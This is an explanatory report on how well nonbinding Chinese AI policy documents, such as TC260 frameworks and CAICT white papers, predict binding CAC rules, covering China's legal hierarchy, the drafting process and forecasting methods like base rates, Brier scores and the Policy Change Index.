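# How well nonbinding Chinese policy documents predict what the state does about AI risk

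## What are these documents, and how can their ideas reach the law?

Chinese ministries, research institutes and technical committees regularly publish documents about AI risk that have no legal force on companies, including white papers, blue books, ethical principles and technical frameworks. Analysts outside China read these nonbinding documents for early signs of what the state will do next, partly because officials draft binding rules mostly out of public view. A binding rule is a law, State Council regulation or ministry rule that companies must obey or risk punishment.

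Two texts show the difference between nonbinding guidance and binding rules. On 14 September 2026 TC260, the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework sorts AI risks into types, grades them and gives guidance to developers, operators and users. Its stated aim is to build "practical consensus". It has no chapter on penalties, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI together with six other bodies. Under Article 21, as the accounting firm PwC explained in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. The two texts are still connected, because TC260 wrote its framework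 under the CAC's guidance.

### The ranks of Chinese texts

China's Legislation Law sets the order of the top three ranks of legal texts. Below those ranks, a text's weight depends on other statutes and on the standing of whoever issues it.

| Text | Who issues it | Force on companies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
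| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binding | Regulations on the Protection of Minors Online |
| Ministry rule (部门规章) | The CAC and other ministries | Binding, within the limits of the two ranks above | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Guiding opinion (指导意见) | The State Council, ministries or party bodies | None directly; it instructs officials | Guiding opinions on algorithms (2021) |
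| Mandatory standard (GB) | The standards authorities | Binding | Standard on labelling AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or a regulator's practice brings it in | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Technical framework | A standards committee such as TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |
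| Institute paper | Think tanks, universities, industry alliances | None | A think tank's white paper or blue book |

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee, with fewer than 200 members, meets about every two months and passes most statutes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, describes the legislature and the State Council as gatekeepers for any national AI law. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he writes that neither had helped make AI rules up to that point, and that most of the bargaining over an AI law would probably take place in the ministries below them. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, noted in January 2026 that China still had no statute devoted to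 AI, so regulators had to rely on general ones.

The legislature can change the law on AI by amending a general statute. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet. Two months later a legislative subcommittee added a ban on violating a person's likeness by technical fabrication to the draft civil code. The subcommittee said that "some ministries" had raised the problem.

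The title of a text is a poor guide to its rank. The State Council called its basic regulation on internet services "measures" (办法), and the CAC used the same word for its ministry rule on generative AI. The form of publication is a more reliable sign. A ministry rule is published as a numbered order with the names of the responsible ministers and a date of entry into force. 国家网信办's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the rule on deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for AI that generates or alters text, images, sound or video), opens with these details and is Order No. 12. The cover of Framework 3.0 has only the committee's name and a month.

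Under the Legislation Law, a ministry rule may not add duties or take away rights without a basis in a law or a State Council text, so the first article of each CAC rule names the texts it is based on. The deep synthesis rule, for example, cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulation on internet services. The CAC can therefore turn a proposal from an institute paper into a rule within months if it fits under an existing statute. A proposal that needs a wholly new power, such as licensing the training of large models, may have to wait for the State Council or the legislature.

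The CAC dates from 2014. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, its central task has always been controlling online content, and it has since extended its reach to cybersecurity and data. It has more than a dozen bureaus and is "one organization with two nameplates", both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party.

The CAC's newest AI rule, the interim measures on human-like interactive services, shows what a text of this rank can require. It has been in force since 15 July 2026 and covers AI companions and similar products. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026), a guide from the newspaper group behind Southern Metropolis Daily, sets out the main duties. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they may not foster emotional dependence that damages a user's real relationships. A provider with at least a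 million registered users, or 100,000 active in a month, must file a security assessment with the provincial branch of the CAC. TC260's framework also lists emotional dependence among the risks of robots that live and work close to people, but it sets no threshold or filing requirement. TC260 published the framework five months after the CAC issued the companion rule, so on this point the nonbinding text came after the binding one.

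Guiding opinions often cause confusion because very senior bodies issue them. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other party and government departments published guiding opinions on algorithms that set a general direction through 2024. In August 2025 the State Council itself issued an opinion on spreading AI through the economy, known as "AI Plus". Regulators cannot fine a company for failing to follow these opinions, but they can expect their own superiors to ask what they have done to carry them out.

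Standards are either mandatory (marked GB) or recommended (marked GB/T). Recommended standards are formally voluntary, but a regulator can treat one as the normal way for a company to show that it has met a vague duty. For example, the deep synthesis rule requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and a 2023 technical document from TC260 sets out how.

TC260 therefore has more influence than its legal powers alone would give it. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body. Its frameworks rank one step below its standards. In *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, the lawyer Mark (2024) described the first framework as "non-binding yet helpful guidance". The committee's members and drafters often work on standards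 too, so they can carry an idea from a framework into a standard.

A new standard may point to a coming rule, or it may only fill in a rule that already exists. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies can bring users and security vendors together to write group standards, which can then lead to industry and national ones (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). On the day the companion rule took effect, Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that the next step was to write supporting standards and refine supervision (郭, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026).

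Ministries also plan this work in advance. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wrote with the CAC's party office and others, sets out which AI standards China should write. It directs the people who write standards but does not bind companies.

### Why a party document directs ministries

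China's constitution gives the power to make laws to the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. The Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, has no such power, and nobody can take a company to court for ignoring one of its outlines. But the party controls the appointment and promotion of ministers, and nearly all of them are party members subject to its discipline, so the officials who draft rules treat Central Committee documents as instructions. The CAC is tied even more closely to the party because it is also a party office under a second name.

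The most important of these documents for AI is the Central Committee's December 2020 outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. Its long list of social and legal problems for the state to address included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which appeared in a passage on internet law. The CAC published draft rules on both within about fourteen months. An article released with the CAC's deep synthesis rule described the rule as a response to the Central Committee's call.

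Sheehan reads the 2020 passage as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the regulator for both topics and got them onto the party's list. On this reading, the outline partly recorded work already under way at the CAC, rather than simply giving an order from above. Such a document is therefore a good sign that a rule will follow, but a weaker sign that the idea came from party leaders.

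Rules on research ethics developed in a similar way. The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft on ethical governance in July 2021, and the Central Committee and the State Council issued a version of it as joint "opinions" in March 2022. In 2023, ministries issued trial measures on ethics review across the sciences. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, regulators issued AI-specific measures in March 2026 that require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and conduct reviews.

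### White papers and blue books

The English term "white paper" covers two kinds of Chinese document with very different authority. A government white paper, such as the 2022 one on a "shared future in cyberspace", is an official policy statement from the State Council's Information Office, usually written with foreign readers in mind and published with an English version. An institute white paper is a research report. Even if the state owns the institute, the report is the work of its researchers, and ministers do not have to agree with it.

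The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank under the industry ministry, is one of the most prolific publishers of institute white papers on AI. It published one on trustworthy AI in 2021 and a blue book on AI governance in 2024. A blue book is a research institute's review of a field, usually yearly, with expert forecasts and proposals, and its colour has no legal meaning. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) has "blue book" on its cover and "research report" in its title. Its copyright notice says that anyone who reuses its text or views should credit the academy, which a government statement of policy would not need to say. The preface opens with the State Council's AI Plus opinion of the previous August, so the report drew on existing policy before offering advice on it.

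The body named on a blue book's cover usually pays for it, from its state budget, research grants or earnings. CAICT's earnings matter because the academy and the industry alliance it leads also evaluate and certify companies' AI products. When CAICT calls for more testing, it is giving expert advice but also promoting a service it provides. Companies sometimes openly share the authorship. 清华大学人工智能国际治理研究院、阿里巴巴集团's *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a paper on global AI governance and China's approach to it, is the joint work of a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI developers. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but a proposal can appear in print because a company would like it to become policy, and that is weaker evidence of what the state will do than a ministry's own interest.

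Another kind of institute text looks like legislation. In March 2024 a group of legal scholars with no legislative authority posted a complete draft AI law, with chapters, numbered articles and an opening clause invoking the constitution. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), which keeps the subtitle "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars".

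News reports often lose these distinctions. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said that "the Chinese government" had issued Framework 3.0. The CAC's notice, carried on the state news agency's website as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), stated more exactly that TC260 issued it under the CAC's guidance, after drafting it with research institutes and companies. Someone who read only the China Daily version could easily mistake a technical committee's advice for a cabinet decision.

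### The policy funnel

Sheehan's "policy funnel" is the best-known model of how an idea gets from a paper of this kind into a numbered order. He broke the finished AI rules into their terms and requirements, traced each one to the place where it first appeared, and sorted what he found into four layers.

Real-world events and conditions are at the top. A new technology, a scandal or a shift in the economy creates a problem that seems to need a rule, and such conditions also limit how much of a burden the rule may impose. For generative AI, the arrival of ChatGPT prompted the rules, while China's wish to keep up in AI and its economic growth prospects limited how burdensome they could be.

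Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology come next, and they determine whether officials see an event as a problem and what kind of problem it is. In a 2018 speech Xi asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. Sheehan argues that Xi has not personally managed AI rules the way he managed the crackdown on private tutoring or the cancellation of Ant Group's share sale. State media have not credited him with directing the AI rules, which lack the uncompromising tone of the policies he did direct. An outsider would therefore be wrong to expect each rule to start with Xi.

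In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", think-tank researchers, law professors, AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over what the problem is and how to solve it. Most nonbinding documents on AI come from this layer. Debate is freer on AI than on other subjects, Sheehan suggests, because the questions are technical and new and ministries have not yet spent decades defending their interests in them. Even so, no one proposes what Xi has openly rejected.

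Finally, ideas reach the party and state bureaucracy, where officials from competing agencies write the text. The CAC led the first wave of rules, drawing on experts from other ministries' think tanks and then bringing those ministries in as co-signatories. The science ministry had led earlier, with the 2017 national AI plan and the 2019 ethical principles, but then became less prominent. Sheehan expected the industry ministry to gain influence as rules moved from online content to industrial uses.

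Sheehan describes the funnel's layers as "porous" and writes that proposals "often pinball forward and backward" between them. In early 2019, for instance, the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance's papers belong to the world of ideas, but the regulator had chosen their topics. Articles in party newspapers are just as hard to place, because some build support for a coming rule and others justify one that officials have already adopted. So a paper that came out before a rule may have influenced it, or both may have come from the same official request.

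Sheehan's method has another limit, which matters more for prediction than for history. He starts from existing rules, so he traces only ideas that succeeded. This can show how a proposal reached the law, but not how many similar proposals from the same institutes failed. A forecaster needs to know how many succeeded and how many failed.

### How the CAC drafts a rule

The last steps from idea to law are better documented, at least in outline. Sheehan reconstructed them from the rules of 2021 and 2022, and notes that their order may vary in other cases.

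The CAC begins by consulting outsiders, because it knows a great deal about controlling online content but has fewer people who understand the technical and legal detail of AI. Officials hold informal talks and workshops and commission reports. More than a hundred experts may contribute to a single regulation. Most offer comments, and a few draft passages themselves. The CAC sometimes forms an "expert drafting small group". It does not always publish the experts' names, though some professors advertise their involvement.

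Which experts are heard on a rule depends on which CAC bureau leads, because each bureau chief has their own network of experts. The final text does not name the bureau, but readers can often infer it from the address for public comments. Sheehan uses this method to attribute the 2021 and 2022 rules to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law and the 2023 draft on generative AI to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. A professor who advised on one rule may therefore have had no part in the next.

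The lead bureau sends its draft to the other bureaus of the CAC, and the draft then goes to other ministries with an interest in it. Both rounds are closed to outsiders, and a proposal can be dropped in either with no public record.

Only then does the CAC publish a draft for public comment, normally under its own name alone. The comment period for the companion rule ran from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). The December draft covered products that engage people in "emotional interaction", and 贾 and 龙, writing for a law firm, remarked that the term might need further clarification. The final text covers only *sustained* emotional interaction, and according to the law and policy journal Just Security it exempts ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. It is not known whether their remark influenced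 the change, and others probably made the same point.

The CAC revises the draft and circulates it among the ministries a second time. The published orders also show that the CAC approves the rule internally between the comment period and publication. According to the official text of the generative AI rule, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a CAC executive meeting approved the rule on 23 May 2023, six weeks after the draft appeared. The ministers' joint signature is dated 10 July. For the deep synthesis rule, 22 days passed between approval and signature.

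The process ends when the agencies jointly sign the rule. Each signatory can help enforce it and can ask for something in return. When the market regulator joined the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, the final version banned using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which the CAC's draft had not done. Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for the ban. The industry and police ministries signed all four rules discussed here, on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and AI companions, while the science ministry signed only the one on generative AI.

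These four rules took between three and ten months to go from public draft to final text. Once a draft is public, predicting that a rule will follow is therefore fairly safe, but it would be harder and more useful to predict the rule before the draft, from what advisers were writing.

### Who advises, and how close they stand

Advisers differ a good deal in their access to the drafters, and the covers of their papers seldom show it.

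The CAC's own institutes are the closest to the regulator. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre both helped TC260 write Framework 3.0, and their staff then explained it to the press. One of them, Wang Zhiwei of the support centre, said that current practice lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. A remark like this from one of the regulator's own institutes arguably deserves more attention than a longer university chapter on the same subject.

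CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which has co-signed each of the four rules, but it has also worked closely with the CAC on AI governance. Regulators commission work from it, and it runs the forums where companies hear what regulators are thinking. The main forum is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which several ministries set up in 2017 and which CAICT leads in practice. Private firms, state-owned enterprises and universities are members. In 2019 the CAC had the alliance create a committee to help it with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, with CAICT in charge and Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. In September 2023 the alliance founded a committee on AI safety and security under the same CAICT director, Shi Lin. Sheehan suggests following that committee for a sense of where regulation is heading. A certificate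 from the alliance does not give a company full legal protection, but it gives the company an idea of what regulators may later require.

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works mainly through reports, some of which draw lessons for China from foreign algorithm rules, and through the standing of its scholars. Its best-known scholar, Xue Lan, has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which published the 2019 principles. This gives the institute a voice with the ministry, which has had a smaller part than the CAC in the binding rules. The institute's ideas can still reach the CAC, but less directly.

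Law professors have the most personal and least predictable access. Sheehan singles out Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law among the scholars who have shaped the debate. Such scholars may join a drafting group, write a commissioned report that never becomes public, or publish an article that an official happens to read. Their influence depends on which bureau is drafting the rule, and it can change with the next one. A scholar may also publish a proposal after the CAC has rejected it in private, and an outside reader would find it hard to tell that article from an early sign of a new rule.

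## How can a document's value as a forecast be measured?

Anyone can check later whether the state adopted a proposal, even though outsiders usually can't find out why an institute or scholar published it. The check only works if the reader writes down in advance what the document is supposed to predict, because most statements about coming regulation are too vague to turn out wrong.

### Turning a signal into a question

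In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should form a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It may well be promising, but it can't be scored as a forecast because Li did not mention a Chinese rule or give a date.

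To be scored, a claim must specify an issue, a kind of binding text and a deadline. For example, a reader might take TC260's Framework 3.0, which covers the risks of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), as a sign that regulation is coming. The reader could then ask whether the CAC or another ministry will issue, by 30 September 2028, a new binding rule that places duties specifically on providers of AI agents. "Binding" excludes another standard or guiding opinion, "specifically" excludes a general rule that happens to cover agents, and the deadline keeps the question from staying open indefinitely. Naming in advance the source that will settle any dispute also helps.

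One public forecasting question on Chinese AI rules shows how much the wording matters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025) opened on 1 May 2025 on the American think tank RAND's forecasting platform. A "yes" required a national law, regulation or administrative measure on AI to take effect between that day and 31 December. Drafts and consultations did not count, and a tracker kept by the law firm White & Case was the final authority on the outcome.

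The definitions are careful, but the question counted rules by the date they took effect, not the date officials issued them. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, to take effect on 1 September. Anyone who knew this could have answered "yes" on the opening day without predicting anything. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law with a clause on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, one day too late to count, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A forecaster who had foreseen the amendment in May would therefore have got no credit for it. RAND later suspended the question, and its page shows no outcome.

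### Hits, misses and lead times

A predicted rule is a hit if officials issued it within the stated time and a miss if they did not. An unforeseen rule is one that no earlier document predicted. Lead time runs from the document's publication to the day officials issue the binding rule.

Without a deadline, almost any proposal can eventually count as a hit. Scholars worked on a proposal for a personal data law in the early 2000s, but the effort faltered, according to a 2023 *Forum* discussion from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese digital policy. China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in 2021. With no deadline, the scholars' work counts as a hit with a lead time of more than fifteen years. A five-year deadline makes it a miss, which is probably how a company that had prepared for the law in 2005 would see it.

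The facts needed to score a case fit into six entries. The Central Committee's 2020 outline, which called for measures on deepfakes, gives this record:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Document | Outline for building a rule of law-based society |
| Issuer | Central Committee of the Communist Party |
| Date | 7 December 2020 |
| Claim | The state will regulate deepfakes by 2025 |
| Outcome | Hit: deep synthesis rule of 25 November 2022 |
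| Lead time | Just under 24 months |

The date of the public draft (28 January 2022) may be more useful to a company than the date of the final rule, because the draft already shows what is coming.

The claim is the hardest entry to record fairly, because a paper can predict the topic of a rule but not the duty it imposes. For example, an institute's paper might propose that companies obtain a licence before they train a large model, and the CAC might then require them only to file details after training. Counting this as a correct prediction would overstate the paper's accuracy, so topic and duty need separate scores.

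### The trouble with starting from finished rules

Most of the evidence that Chinese policy papers predict rules comes from working backwards from finished rules. Sheehan hopes that tracing those rules back through the policy funnel will also help predict new ones.

Because he starts from rules that exist, only successful ideas enter his sample, a flaw that statisticians call selection on the outcome. Suppose a researcher finds that a think-tank paper came before every one of four AI rules. That is a perfect record for the rules, but not necessarily for the papers. If the same think tanks had published proposals on 200 topics and only those four became rules, a reader who took each proposal as a sign of regulation would have been wrong 98% of the time. (The 200 is invented, and nobody has published the true count.)

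DigiChina's discussion of a 2023 expert draft of an AI law notes that some expert drafts feed directly into the legislature's work and visibly influence the official draft, while others have no effect. Someone who started from the official drafts would find only the expert drafts that influenced them.

Tracing rules back to their sources is still useful because it shows which channels lead to rules. Before Sheehan's research, a foreign reader had little reason to follow an industry alliance's committee on recommendation algorithms more closely than any other committee. Institutes publish far more than one person can read, so a forecaster needs to know where past rules came from to decide what to follow. Medical researchers who study a rare disease often take a similar approach, starting with patients and looking back at their histories, because following healthy people until a few fall ill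 would take too long. But they also look back at the histories of similar people who did not fall ill. Sheehan's studies have no equivalent comparison group of similar proposals that did not become rules.

A researcher can measure how well documents predict rules by choosing the documents before looking at what followed them. For example, the researcher could take every AI white paper that CAICT published in one year, list the proposals in each, and check after three years which ones had become binding. Ideally, the person listing the proposals would not know what happened next, since it is easy to read a rule into a vague paragraph once the rule exists. Choosing the best-known papers would bias the result, because some became well known only after a rule followed them.

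A study that follows policy papers forward to the rules that result will miss any rule that no paper predicted. To count unforeseen rules, a researcher has to start with the rules and look for earlier papers that predicted them, so a full score needs both methods.

### Causes and shared causes

A document can precede a rule without causing it. If CAC officials copy a duty from a CAICT report, the report helped cause the rule. But if the release of ChatGPT leads an institute to write a paper and the CAC to write a rule, the rule would have come without the paper.

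A document can forecast a rule whether it influenced the rule or only reflected the same causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because low air pressure lies behind both. A document's score therefore depends on whether documents like it appear more often before rules than when no rule follows, regardless of whether officials read them.

A document tells an outsider more when the cause it shares with later state action is hidden than when it is public. By early 2023 anybody could see that chatbots had arrived, so an institute paper about them added little. In 2019, the CAC privately asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes, and the alliance's papers gave outsiders evidence of the request.

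A company may sponsor a paper in the hope of persuading officials to adopt a favourable rule. If many companies do this, the number of papers rises while the number of official requests stays the same, and the papers become a poorer guide to policy even if nothing has changed inside the CAC.

### What a signal adds to the base rate

A base rate is how often a kind of event happens across comparable cases, before anyone considers evidence about a particular case. Which cases count as comparable is a matter of judgment. The CAC's published drafts have a high base rate of adoption, as the four AI rules show. The share of items in legislative plans that become law on time is another possible base rate. Nobody has a good figure for proposals in institute papers, though the rate is surely much lower than for drafts.

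The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose institutes make 1,000 proposals for AI rules and 100 become binding within three years, a base rate of 10%. A reader is considering two signals. The broad one is that an institute white paper mentions the issue. The narrow one is that a regulator's own institute proposes a specific duty that fits under an existing law.

| Signal | Appears before rules | Appears without a rule following | Chance of a rule, given the signal |
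|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80 of 100 (80%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 80 of 440, about 18% |
| Narrow | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 60 of 105, about 57% |

The broad signal raises the chance of a rule from 10% to only 18%, because so many failed proposals share it. The narrow signal raises the chance to 57%. Someone who looked only at the 100 finished rules would wrongly rank the broad signal higher, since it came before 80 of them and the narrow one came before only 60.

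The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The broad signal is twice as common before rules as otherwise (80% versus 40%), so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9. The narrow signal is twelve times as common (60% versus 5%), so it raises the odds to 12 to 9. A stock phrase that is equally common in successful and failed proposals does not change the odds, however prominent it is.

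### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a forecast stated as a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026*. The site's forecasters gave "yes" an 83% chance, and the question resolved "yes" in May 2024. The forecast's score is (1 − 0.83)², or about 0.03. If the answer had been "no", the score would have been 0.83², or about 0.69. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

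A forecast can get a low score just because the event was unlikely. The 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2025, and a 35% chance that they would do so before 2030. The 1% forecast scores 0.0001, but anyone who assumed that nothing would happen would have scored about as well. A forecaster therefore has to score better than someone who uses only the base rate. In the invented example, giving every proposal a 10% chance produces an average score of 0.090. Using the broad signal correctly lowers the average only to 0.085, while using the narrow signal lowers it to 0.064.

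Analysts of Chinese policy seldom state probabilities. Sheehan wrote in July 2023 that a draft of the national AI law "could be released in late 2023 or 2024". He specified an issue, a kind of text and a period, which is more than most writers do, and no official draft appeared in that time. But his Brier score depends on what probability he meant by "could". It would be 0.09 if he meant 30% and 0.64 if he meant 80%.

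China has issued only a handful of binding rules devoted to AI, so a few lucky guesses can make a poor method look good. Adding more documents doesn't necessarily help. Ten papers on chatbots from the spring of 2023 were all written in response to the same development, so the generative AI rule that followed is closer to one successful forecast than to ten.

### The Policy Change Index

The most ambitious attempt to forecast Chinese policy from published text is the Policy Change Index, which Chan and Zhong (2018) built in *Reading China* from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The April 2019 version of their data contains 1.9 million articles from 1946 onwards.

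Chan and Zhong train a neural network to guess whether each article appeared on the front page, rather than searching the articles for policy words. Party leaders assign subjects to the newspaper and approve its main editorials, so the front page is a reasonable guide to what they consider important. For every quarter, the network learns from the previous five years of articles, with a fifth held back for testing. Chan and Zhong then compare how well it does on the held-back articles and on those from the new quarter. If the newspaper's priorities have not changed, the two results should be close.

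They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted front-page articles that really were on the front page) and recall (the share of real front-page articles that the network found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The index uses F1 scores rather than simple accuracy because only about 12% of the articles were on the front page, so a network that always answered "no" would be right 88% of the time. The index is the absolute difference between the network's F1 score on the old articles and its F1 score on the new quarter. For example, scores of 0.70 and 0.55 would give an index of 0.15.

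The network's predictions can suddenly get better or worse. Before 1993, reformers and conservatives in the party were at odds, and the network had trouble learning which articles belonged on the front page. Its predictions suddenly improved in early 1993, because articles on markets and private enterprise began appearing where it predicted. They got worse in early 2004, as articles on the countryside and social security moved onto the front page. To find out what had changed, Chan and Zhong sampled articles and sorted them by topic by hand.

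The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, their acceleration in 1993 and their slowdown in the mid-2000s. It gave no advance sign of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the stimulus package of 2008, and did not register the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown at all. Plausible explanations are that Mao began the Cultural Revolution covertly, the stimulus responded to a sudden foreign crisis, and the newspaper printed almost nothing about Tiananmen. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms.

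That last result deserves some caution. Chan and Zhong took their list of real policy changes from histories of the period, and they set neither a minimum size for a spike nor a deadline for the change to follow, so few spikes would ever count as false alarms. When the index rose in early 2013, they matched the rise to both a revival of Maoist ideology and a renewal of market reform, which point in opposite directions. They also acknowledge that their network used a numerical representation of Chinese words that other researchers had trained on the newspaper's text up to 2017, so even its guesses about the 1950s drew on later language. According to the project's code page, Policy Change Index, results will change as the models improve, so the current series is not a record of what a reader would have seen at the time.

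They did make one forecast before the outcome was known. From spikes in early 2018 and early 2019, they concluded that China was unlikely to make credible commitments on American trade demands, such as shrinking the state sector and protecting intellectual property. Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, counts this as a success because the talks soon collapsed. But in January 2020 the two governments signed a partial deal with a chapter on intellectual property, and the forecast had no deadline or definition of "credible", so it is hard to say whether it was right. In a second study, described in a 2020 Mercatus Center article, they tried to predict whether and when Beijing would crack down on protesters in Hong Kong by comparing the newspaper's daily coverage with its coverage of the Tiananmen protests. This question was much more specific,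 but they had only one earlier crackdown to learn from.

The apparent use of AI to draft official documents is a newer problem for machine reading of them. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector of AI-written text over about 3,000 American and Chinese government-related documents. The detector flagged almost nothing in 2021, but by 2026 it flagged an average of 13% of the text of each CAC document and 11% of each science ministry document. They did not test the People's Daily, and such detectors make mistakes, especially in languages where few outsiders have checked them. Still, a method that treats a change in language as a change in policy could wrongly indicate a new priority when only the drafting tool has changed.

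The index is probably too coarse for AI rules. It registers shifts in the national agenda, and the CAC can issue a rule on chatbots without much change to the front page.

### Graded warnings before the use of force

A much older method judges a statement by who issued it and how it is worded. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller (2013) examined the warnings that Chinese officials issued in crises from 1950 to 2004. They ranked the sources on three scales, which run from provincial leaders to the party's general secretary, from a foreign ministry press briefing to a formal government statement, and from minor People's Daily commentary to an editorial. They also listed stock phrases in rising order of threat, from "playing with fire" to "we will certainly counterattack".

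The 1979 attack on Vietnam fits the pattern best. In July 1978 regional officials protested about border incidents. On 7 November the foreign ministry said that China had shown restraint and that Vietnam should not mistake this for weakness. Three days later the People's Daily warned Hanoi in an editorial not to "turn a deaf ear", and on 25 December it published another saying that China had given "clear warning in advance". Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February 1979, less than eight weeks after the second editorial.

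Godwin and Miller's sample is better than Sheehan's in one respect, because it includes crises that did not end in war. China issued warnings in nine crises and used force in four of them. It fought in Korea in 1950, in India in 1962, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. It stopped short of war in the other five, which were the American war in Vietnam in 1965–68 and four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004. These counts depend on how force and warning are defined. Chinese anti-aircraft units fired on American planes over North Vietnam, and Godwin and Miller treat 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol, as a possible exception to the rule that China warns before it risks a major war.

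Stronger warnings did not predict military action in the Taiwan cases either. China issued its sharpest warnings in 1999, after Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", but took no military action. Its milder warnings in 1995 were followed by missile tests and military exercises. Godwin and Miller did not collect warnings from outside their chosen crises, so their study can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are followed by no action.

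Some of their advice also applies to AI. Much of the threatening vocabulary also appears in minor commentary, where it means little, and they conclude that the authority of the source matters more than the theme. They also found that the ladders change. The highest form of People's Daily article had disappeared by the time they wrote, so an analyst would need to recheck the signals from one decade to the next. The ladders include only texts that speak for the party or the state, so institute white papers would not appear on them.

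Their warnings are also conditional, unlike ordinary forecasts. They describe what China will do unless an opponent changes course, so peace can mean that the warning worked. A fair score would count only the cases in which the opponent did not change course. Regulators may create the same problem when they tell an industry that a rule is coming. If companies then change their behaviour and the ministry drops the plan, the document will look like a failed forecast, even though the officials meant what they wrote.

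## How well did such documents predict rules for earlier technologies?

China regulated the internet long before AI, so the outcomes of many early policy papers on older technologies are now known. Some binding rules followed within about two years, but the personal data law came sixteen years after the first full draft of such a law, and a telecoms law did not appear in the five-year term for which it was planned.

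### How narrow internet rules became the Cybersecurity Law

According to Sheehan, ministries governed the internet with narrow rules for much of the 2000s and early 2010s, and the state later built a broad statute on those rules. The legislature passed that statute, the Cybersecurity Law, on 7 November 2016, and it took effect in June 2017.

CAICT's *互联网法律白皮书* (2018), a white paper on internet law, ends with a dated list of rules. In December 2012 the Standing Committee passed a short decision on protecting information online. In July 2013 the industry ministry issued one rule on the personal data that telecoms and internet companies hold and another requiring phone users to register under their real names. The CAC issued rules on messaging apps in August 2014, account names in February 2015, and search engines and mobile apps in June 2016.

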